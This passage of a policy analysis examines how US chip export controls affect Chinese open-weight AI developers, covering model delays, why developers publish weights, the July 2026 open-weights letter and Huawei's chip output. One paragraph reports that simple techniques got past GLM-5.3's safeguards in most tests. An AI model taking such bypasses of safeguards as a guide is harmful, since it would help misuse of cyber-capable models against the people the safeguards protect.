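This forecast comes from unnamed sources and concerns a complete cut-off. The November rule doesn't go that far, because it doesn't restrict small rentals and lets BIS license larger ones. But Moonshot appears to have made the forecast for its own planning, so it is probably not just a public complaint.

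Another rough estimate comes from DeepSeek's hardware. V4-Pro's main training run would have taken about five and a half months on the cluster used for V3, compared with two months on about 2,100 Blackwells. Without Blackwells, V4-Pro might therefore have come out three or four months later, or even later if DeepSeek had also had to slow down its experiments. This assumes that DeepSeek had no other chips to add to the V3 cluster.

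Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November, but new US chip restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months.

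The November rule can hardly explain all of these delays, because it had been in force for only a week when the reports appeared, and data centres that already served Chinese companies have until February to get a licence. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) also blames OpenAI's and Anthropic's new barriers to copying from their models. Those barriers would have slowed Chinese developers even with plenty of chips.

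The slowdown also began before the rule. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) points out that Chinese companies released only smaller, cheaper models from late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in October. This lull followed Anthropic's crackdown on copying. 佘 argues that K3.1 Pro proves Chinese developers can progress without copying. However, Maier explains that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and mainly added reinforcement learning, so the model doesn't show that the company had enough chips for another large main training run.

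### Did the controls work?

Critics of the controls can point out that after four years of restrictions, anyone can download Chinese weights that are close to the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index when it became available to paying users in October. GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Willison writes that no open-weight model had ever scored so high relative to the frontier. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) had already described American AI policy as being at a crossroads.

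Chinese developers also needed surprisingly little compute to get this close. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, just below GPT-5's 150, and came out less than six months after it. Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the compute that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for GPT-5. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, Moonshot should still have needed about 60 per cent as much as OpenAI. On this evidence, a developer following others can do without most of the chips that the leaders use, so withholding chips delays it only slightly.

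Supporters of the controls can reply that a developer this efficient might have taken the lead with ten times as many chips. Chinese models remain behind on every measure described here. Their developers say chips hold them back, and smuggled chips sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that the shortage is real. Near-frontier Chinese weights also seem to have depended on Blackwell chips that the controls were supposed to withhold, or on a gap in the rules that let companies rent them. If so, V4 and K3 are evidence that the controls leaked, and tighter ones could still work. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the companies now face tighter controls and the crackdown on copying.

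Chip controls have not prevented Chinese developers from publishing near-frontier weights, as critics point out. Supporters are probably right that the controls caused some delay, because companies wouldn't pay double for chips that made no difference. The length of the delay is still a guess, but the V4 and Moonshot estimates suggest that losing a major source of chips sets a developer back roughly three to six months per major release. Chinese developers kept some access to such chips, so the controls have probably delayed them by less than that so far.

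The next year will be a better test. If BIS enforces the limit on renting and K4 still arrives in January, the supporters' case will be much weaker. A long delay would support their case, but only partly if American companies also block copying.

### What is a delay of a few months worth?

For someone who wants dangerous weights withheld, a delay of a few months helps only if defenders use the time. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before anyone can download a similar model without safeguards.

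Defenders can use that time to find vulnerabilities. Organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within five months Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic sells a competing model, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

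After a flaw is found, someone must write a fix and users must install it. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining known flaws every three months. A three-month delay would then halve the number that attackers could exploit when the weights came out, and a six-month delay would leave a quarter. In practice, the work also uncovers new flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October and expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off, so five months was evidently not enough to find and fix them all.

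A delay of a few months would help much less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Companies can fix software in days or weeks, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer. A short delay might still give governments time to test a model or negotiate with its developer.

American open-weight models also limit how much delay chip controls on China can cause. If Chinese developers had published nothing, anyone could still have downloaded Ergo on 3 December. On that date Ergo was 177 days behind the closed frontier and K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, so the best published weights would have been at most 12 weeks further behind. The difference would have been larger before Ergo's release on 1 December. It might also be larger without Chinese open models to compete with, because Taboga finds that American laboratories released open-weight models partly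 in response to R1.

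## Does a shortage of chips make developers publish more or less?

A chip shortage doesn't seem to make developers publish much more or less. Chinese developers kept publishing weights in 2025 and 2026 while they were short of chips, and American and European companies that could buy any chip they could afford also kept publishing. A shortage affects who can train a model and what they charge for it, but whether they publish seems to depend more on what else they sell and what their founders want. A limit based on nationality can cover about six in ten of the companies that have recently published notable models, but a much smaller share of the computing power that could produce one.

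### Two opposite effects

Developers need chips to run their models for paying customers. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the same model, and competition lowers the price. Suppose the lower price costs the developer $1 for every million tokens it sells. A developer with enough chips to serve 100 billion tokens a day then loses $100,000 a day by publishing, and one with ten times as many chips and customers loses $1 million. A developer short of chips therefore loses less revenue by publishing. It also gains more, because other hosts can serve the users it would have turned away. Outside engineers may improve the software, and the publicity attracts staff.

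However, a developer with more customers than it can serve can raise its price, as long as nobody else offers the same model. Publishing would then cost it more than $1 per million tokens. Scarce chips also make the next training run more expensive, and investors who pay for it will want revenue from the current model.

The effect of a shortage depends largely on whether other hosts have chips that the developer lacks. An American cloud company can run DeepSeek's weights on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't sell to DeepSeek without a licence. If every host were as short of chips as DeepSeek, publishing the weights would help DeepSeek's users much less.

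### Why DeepSeek says it publishes

In a 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave reasons for publishing that had little to do with chips. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage, since even OpenAI couldn't stop others from catching up, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff, who enjoy seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that the company lost nothing by it. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved from open to closed models, Liang replied that DeepSeek would not do the same.

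DeepSeek had little to lose by publishing its models while it was hardly trying to make money, but by 2026 it had more. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* examines leaked minutes of a meeting with investors, in which Liang named business customers as the largest source of revenue. They must be paying DeepSeek to run its models, because its licence lets anyone run them elsewhere for free. The service can still be very profitable. DeepSeek calculated in February 2025 that R1 brought in $562,027 on an average day, with a profit equal to 545 per cent of cost.

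Unofficial transcripts of the meeting give more detail, though Liang has not confirmed the recording. In The Low Down's translation, he tells investors that selling access could support a listed company even if DeepSeek's technical progress stopped. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, reports that Liang also says openness has not left DeepSeek with less and may even have helped. Wu objects that nobody can see what DeepSeek would have earned with closed models.

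Liang blamed the chip shortage for the size of DeepSeek's models. He said the company trains the largest models its resources allow and would train larger ones if it could. By this account, the shortage limits what DeepSeek can publish, but the company decides to publish for other reasons.

### Shortages led to higher prices

DeepSeek published the weights of both V4-Pro and V4-Flash, although it was openly short of chips when it released V4 in April 2026. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected trouble serving enough users until Huawei shipped new machines in the second half of the year.

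Even at the higher price, V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output, compared with $30 for OpenAI's model and $25 for Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). Fortune also reports that other Chinese developers had raised prices and dropped unlimited subscriptions. A month later, DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount on V4-Pro permanent but did not confirm whether a better supply of Huawei chips had made this possible, according to Digital Pakistan.

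DeepSeek has also received some of the outside help that publishing is supposed to bring. In August, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) explained how to run the model efficiently on H20s, with separate set-ups for fast replies and for large numbers of users. Anyone with H20s, including DeepSeek's competitors, can use these methods.

### Moonshot and Alibaba

A chip shortage explains Moonshot's decision to publish Kimi K3's weights only if the company saw the shortage coming, because it had promised the weights before it ran out of capacity. It stopped accepting new subscribers within days of the launch, then released the weights so that others could run the model.

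Moonshot also wanted paying customers. Taboga puts K3's price at $15 per million tokens of output, half that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times that of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In April, Moonshot charged $4 for an earlier Kimi model, which was smaller and cost less to run. It sold access to K3.1 Pro in October before publishing the weights in November. Waiting made it the only seller for a while, and it could still get the benefits of openness afterwards. This motive is inferred from the dates, and Moonshot could also have used the time for testing or to help other hosts prepare.

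Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3.6 Max, one of its strongest, closed in April 2026. This fits the idea that companies with more capacity have more to lose by publishing, because Alibaba owns a large cloud business and can serve many customers itself. It probably publishes other models partly to attract customers to that cloud. Taboga offers some indirect support for this. When K3 came out, Alibaba's shares fell by 0.7 per cent, while Z.ai's fell by 35.1 per cent and MiniMax's by 17.1 per cent. Taboga attributes the difference to Alibaba's other businesses, which can also make money from AI, though other news moved share prices that week too.

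Chinese developers also have a reason to publish weights that doesn't depend on a chip shortage. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence, so foreign customers may not want to send them data. If the weights are published, customers can run the model on their own machines or use a host they trust. Openness seems to help Chinese models spread. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories fell from 62 per cent of use in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. These closed models' total use still almost tripled because the market grew so fast.

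### Pressure from Beijing and from investors

The Chinese government may still be undecided about how to balance open source with security, but its funding has not obviously pushed developers towards closed models. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a state-backed chip investment fund was due to join DeepSeek's funding round, even as Liang told investors that open-source research came before profit. This suggests that the government tolerated DeepSeek's open-source policy at the time, but it is weak evidence that the government wanted it. If the government turned against open source, Chinese companies could stop publishing even if their supply of chips stayed the same.

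Investors may gain more influence over whether DeepSeek publishes its weights. The company relied on Liang's own money until 2026, when rising costs led it to seek outside funds. Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported for The Information that in July it was planning a possible listing in Shanghai the next year and that its revenue was running at $400 million a year or more. After the leak from the investor meeting, Liang reportedly paused a new funding round and postponed the listing. Public shareholders would have more reason than Liang to object to competitors selling DeepSeek's work. If they prevail, DeepSeek might start by delaying the release of its weights, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

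### Publishers with all the chips they can afford

Companies that faced no chip ban published strong models before DeepSeek did. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) dates the practice at the frontier to Meta's first LLaMA model in February 2023. OpenAI and Mistral, the two companies that Liang's interviewer cited as having closed their models, have both since published weights. Mistral released Large 4, with a trillion parameters, in October 2026, and Amazon released Ergo in December.

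Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and, in some cases, their training data and recipes. Taboga compares such releases with the spread of free software in the 1990s. A company that controls something scarce gains when the products used alongside it become cheap. Free models give people more reason to buy Nvidia's chips or rent Amazon's machines, so having plenty of chips is a reason for both companies to publish. This is an inference from their businesses, but it explains their releases better than a chip shortage does, since neither company has one.

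The American companies with the best models are more selective about what they publish. OpenAI's open models are fast and can run on very little hardware, and Google's Gemma models are lightweight versions of its technology. Both companies keep their strongest models closed. They have the most chips and would lose the most sales by publishing, which fits the first of the two effects. But they also cite safety, and they could have both motives.

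### The July 2026 letter

The launch of K3 led some US officials to consider banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, and more than 270 by 3 August.

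The signatories argue that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept legal action against unlawful copying. They don't mention export controls, but they ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, evidently because they expect more chips to lead to more open models.

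Many signatories would profit from this. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run open models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent them out. Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies had raised concerns about open weights. David Sacks, a Trump administration adviser, warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. Yet OpenAI and Google signed within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

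Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He instead proposed stricter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

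Amodei disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, and gives biological weapons as a case where attack could be much easier than defence. He wants tests to settle such questions before models are released, and says the tests would have to include Chinese models to be effective.

He supports chip controls mainly because he worries that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models, and he thinks the danger is the same whether or not that government publishes them. The worst model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. He expects chip controls to reduce the misuse of open models only indirectly, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of US law. So even a leading supporter of the controls doesn't present them as a way to make developers keep their weights private.

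### How many publishers can the controls reach?

Neither the letter's signatories nor Amodei wants to ban open weights, so American publishers are unlikely to face a ban soon. Chip controls based on nationality apply only to publishers from other countries.

Since 2024, at least 16 companies have published notable open-weight models. Ten are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi, Ant Group, StepFun and Meituan. The other six are Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Mistral. By this rough count, the controls can reach 63 per cent of publishers, including those with the best open models of late 2026. The count excludes smaller developers and gives a company that publishes its best work the same weight as one that publishes a minor model.

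The chip controls cover only a small share of the capacity to train a model worth publishing. About a tenth of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, not counting chips rented abroad, and most of the rest belongs to companies that could publish a frontier model whenever they chose.

Suppose each of the 16 companies had a 10 per cent chance of publishing a model with some dangerous ability, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so would be 81 per cent. If the controls stopped all ten Chinese companies, that chance would fall to 47 per cent. But if each company had a 50 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of the remaining six would publish such a model would still be 98 per cent. So the controls could make a real difference only if the companies they did not stop were unlikely to publish such a model.

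## Can Chinese-made chips replace restricted ones?

Chinese companies already make enough AI chips for a training run the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's, but there is little evidence that anyone has completed such a run on them. Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because China can't make enough fast memory. Chinese chips are therefore likely to undermine a limit on models like today's open ones well before they undermine a limit on frontier models.

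### Logic, memory, packaging, networking and software

A training chip is a package of several pieces of silicon, and training a large model takes thousands of them working together. Epoch AI compares Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's on each thing needed to make these packages and get them to work together.

| Requirement | What it does | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Do the arithmetic | SMIC, the leading Chinese chip factory company, fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC |
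| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Feeds data to the logic dies quickly | Chinese factories have only begun to make it in volume and are two generations behind |
| Packaging | Joins logic and memory in one device | A relative strength, after decades of doing this work for foreign firms |
| Networking | Lets chips exchange data | Huawei links 384 chips in one fast system, against Nvidia's 72 |
| Software | Keeps the chips busy | Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA |

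US export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements until after 2030. Huawei can compensate with larger dies, but these are more likely to contain a defect. If a factory has *d* defects per square millimetre, the share of dies of area *A* that are good is roughly *e*^(−*dA*). A process that produces good dies 70 per cent of the time for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would do so only 12 per cent of the time for an AI chip of 800 square millimetres.

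This probably explains why Huawei cut its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to about 400 in the new Ascend 950. At the same defect rate, that would raise the share of good dies from 18 to 35 per cent. Huawei reportedly got many of the 910C's dies from TSMC through another company, Sophgo, in breach of US controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that in Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chip was less powerful than its predecessor.

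Memory is the tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But most Ascend chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks abroad before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled HBM and on what CXMT, China's largest memory maker, can produce.

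Huawei has designed around the shortage. The 950PR uses slower memory, which suits it to processing users' prompts, and Huawei is saving HBM for the 950DT, which it markets for training as well. Huawei has also designed its own HBM and will present it at a conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The design won't help much until a factory can make it in quantity.

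### How much will China produce?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The chip counts below are its median estimates. The last column is calculated from the chips' rated speeds, so it doesn't add up exactly.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
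| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, Huawei's output reaches at most 6 per cent of Nvidia's. These figures compare rated performance, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap wider.

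Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese production, which would put China's 2026 output at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk found a similar share: by April, China had made 904,000 H100-equivalents in total, of which Huawei had made about 700,000 and Alibaba, Cambricon, Hygon and Baidu most of the rest. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that without any exports or smuggling to China, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026.

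Huawei's output may not grow in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory to rise from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about a million in 2028. A steady growth rate would give about 350,000 in 2027, compared with nearly 50 million for Nvidia. Another 750,000 of the 950PR chips would bring Huawei to about 730,000, still below its total 2026 output, because it will no longer have foreign memory. Smuggled memory or a faster chip could change this. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters, but it also admits that supply can't keep up with demand.

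Repeating V4-Pro's main training run in two months would take the equivalent of about 5,700 H100s, or 0.6 per cent of Huawei's 2026 chip output. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM alone would be enough for about 20 such clusters. A three-month run the size of Grok 4's would take 22 per cent of Huawei's 2026 chip output, much of which has slow memory. For a run like V4-Pro's, getting the chips to train a model reliably is therefore a bigger obstacle than getting enough of them.

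### Training on Ascend chips

DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. It predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, but will train on Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

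There has been some progress since. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that V4-Pro had been post-trained on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). In July, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) described in detail how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute post-trained both V4 models on 910Cs. The team started from DeepSeek's published weights and adjusted all of them to make the models better at planning problems such as scheduling and deliveries.

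With the standard open-source set-up, the chips achieved only 11.67 per cent of their rated speed on V4-Pro. Communication between chips took up more than half of the processing time. One step in V4's compressed attention took another large share, with the arithmetic units mostly idle while they waited for data. The team divided the model among the chips differently, overlapped communication with computation and merged many small operations into fewer large ones. It also built an AI agent that rewrote low-level programs, tested them on the chip and kept the faster versions. On one group of 14 operations, the agent doubled the speed on average. After these changes, the chips reached 34.22 per cent of their rated speed, about the same share as DeepSeek achieved with V3 on Nvidia's H800s.

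If 910Cs could sustain that rate, about 7,200 of them could complete V4-Pro's main run in two months, but the paper doesn't show that they can sustain it. Its long stability test used the smaller model, V4-Flash, on 128 processors and ran for 800 steps. Each step used 128 texts of up to 8,192 tokens, so the test covered at most 840 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many.

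In a main training run, thousands of chips work together for months, so there is much more time for chips to fail and for the model's error to jump suddenly. Still, the paper shows that a group with only Huawei chips can substantially modify a near-frontier model once someone has published its weights.

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the best public evidence of a main training run without Nvidia chips. Unemployment Labs quotes Meituan as saying it used "AI ASIC superpods", which are systems of specialised chips. "SuperPoD" is Huawei's name for its largest systems, but Meituan's phrase doesn't identify the maker or the country, and Google's TPUs are also ASICs. The weights show no Nvidia fingerprint, which fits Meituan's account but doesn't prove it.

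Other developers have been slower to switch. Alibaba, for example, designs its own AI chips but still appears to train on Nvidia's.

### DeepSeek's order and its work on Huawei's designs

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Based on rated speed, these chips would equal about 81,000 H100s, 14 times the cluster that V4-Pro needed. If they ran as efficiently as the H800s that trained V3, they could match Grok 4's training compute in about seven months.

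However, one person familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that DeepSeek currently intends only to run its models on these chips, not to train on them. Сизов's *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (2026) relays the story and adds that Huawei may need more than a year to fill the order. A shortage of memory and other parts limits 950DT output to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026, and Huawei has other customers. The chip is due in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), so most of DeepSeek's order would arrive in 2027 or later.

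This seems to conflict with Liang's remark to investors about getting training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter. The Information reports that he also called training on more Chinese chips a major priority. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or it may want to test a small number of chips before risking a main training run on them.

Chinese chips would help DeepSeek train models even if it used them only to run models for users. Moving customers to Huawei's Ascend chips frees some of its Nvidia chips for research and training. Chinese chips can therefore weaken a limit on training compute before anyone trains a large model on them.

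DeepSeek is also helping to design Huawei's future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*. Hess (2026), in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia*, describes the relationship as closer than usual for a supplier and customer. Nvidia built much of its software lead by working with leading developers, who pushed its chips to their limits and found bottlenecks that Nvidia then fixed in software or in its next design. Epoch AI thinks this process has barely begun for Huawei but could benefit it, especially because Chinese developers publish so much about their models.

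### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Opponents of chip controls argue that a ban on Nvidia's products gives Huawei the customers and revenue it needs to catch up. In a 2025 report to the US government, obtained by The Wire China, Nvidia warned that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if the ban continued. It said Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* adds that Chinese chip production has sped up as US controls have tightened. That is only a correlation, and production would probably have risen anyway during a worldwide AI boom.

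Supporters reply that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the US did. China's own restrictions are good evidence for this. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, but the Chinese government has kept Nvidia out of the market. It evidently thinks that building up Chinese chipmakers is worth some delay for Chinese AI developers.

Chris McGuire, who helped design the US controls, argues that Nvidia leads largely because China can't buy the best chipmaking machines. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC for its dies if it could have made that many itself. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Nvidia wants to sell chips and McGuire is defending a policy he worked on. But Nvidia's claim about global demand is implausible under every published estimate. Nvidia forecast that Huawei would sell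 a million chips in 2025, more than Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000, and even a million would have supplied only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia's chips did.

The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on selling chips to China raises demand for Huawei's products, while bans on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many it can make. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so for now extra demand can't raise its output much. But that demand can still help fund new factories and persuade more developers to use Huawei's software, which will matter more once China has enough memory. So the case for selling Nvidia chips to China to hold Huawei back is weak today but could be stronger in 2028.

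### Dates and output figures to watch

In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, in both chip performance and the amount of computing power it produces. Several developments before then would show whether the limit on China's chip access is ending sooner.

| When | What to look for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
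| Early 2027 | Huawei delivers 950DTs in systems of 8,192 chips | One system could repeat V4-Pro's main run in under three months, if the software works |
| During 2027 | A developer documents a run of about 10^25 FLOP on Chinese chips | The best open models of 2026 would no longer depend on American chips |
| End of 2027 | CXMT starts 55,000 wafers of HBM a month, up from 30,000 a year earlier | Much faster growth would mean Epoch AI's forecasts are too low |
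| Late 2028 | The Ascend 970 comes close to Nvidia's B200 from 2024, and Huawei makes a million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM | Huawei could supply several large developers without foreign memory |
| 2030 | Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year | This is Epoch AI's optimistic case, and equals 12 to 18 per cent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028 |

Huawei also plans to start stacking logic dies in its Ascend chips in 2030, which would let it fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Nvidia expects to do the same in 2028 with denser dies.

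The second row matters most for keeping a fixed ability out of published models. If the compute needed for V4-Pro's abilities falls threefold a year, a training run that takes 7,200 of Huawei's 910Cs today will take about 800 in two years. Once one developer shows that Chinese chips can handle a main training run, restricting American chips will do little to stop others from reaching V4-Pro's level.

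Frontier models are different because the compute needed to train them keeps growing. Training GPT-6 Astra would have taken about 389,000 H100s running for three months. If the compute used in the largest runs only doubles each year, far slower than its recent growth, a run in late 2028 will need 1.6 million H100s for the same period. That is more computing power than Huawei is likely to produce in all of 2028 using Chinese-made memory.
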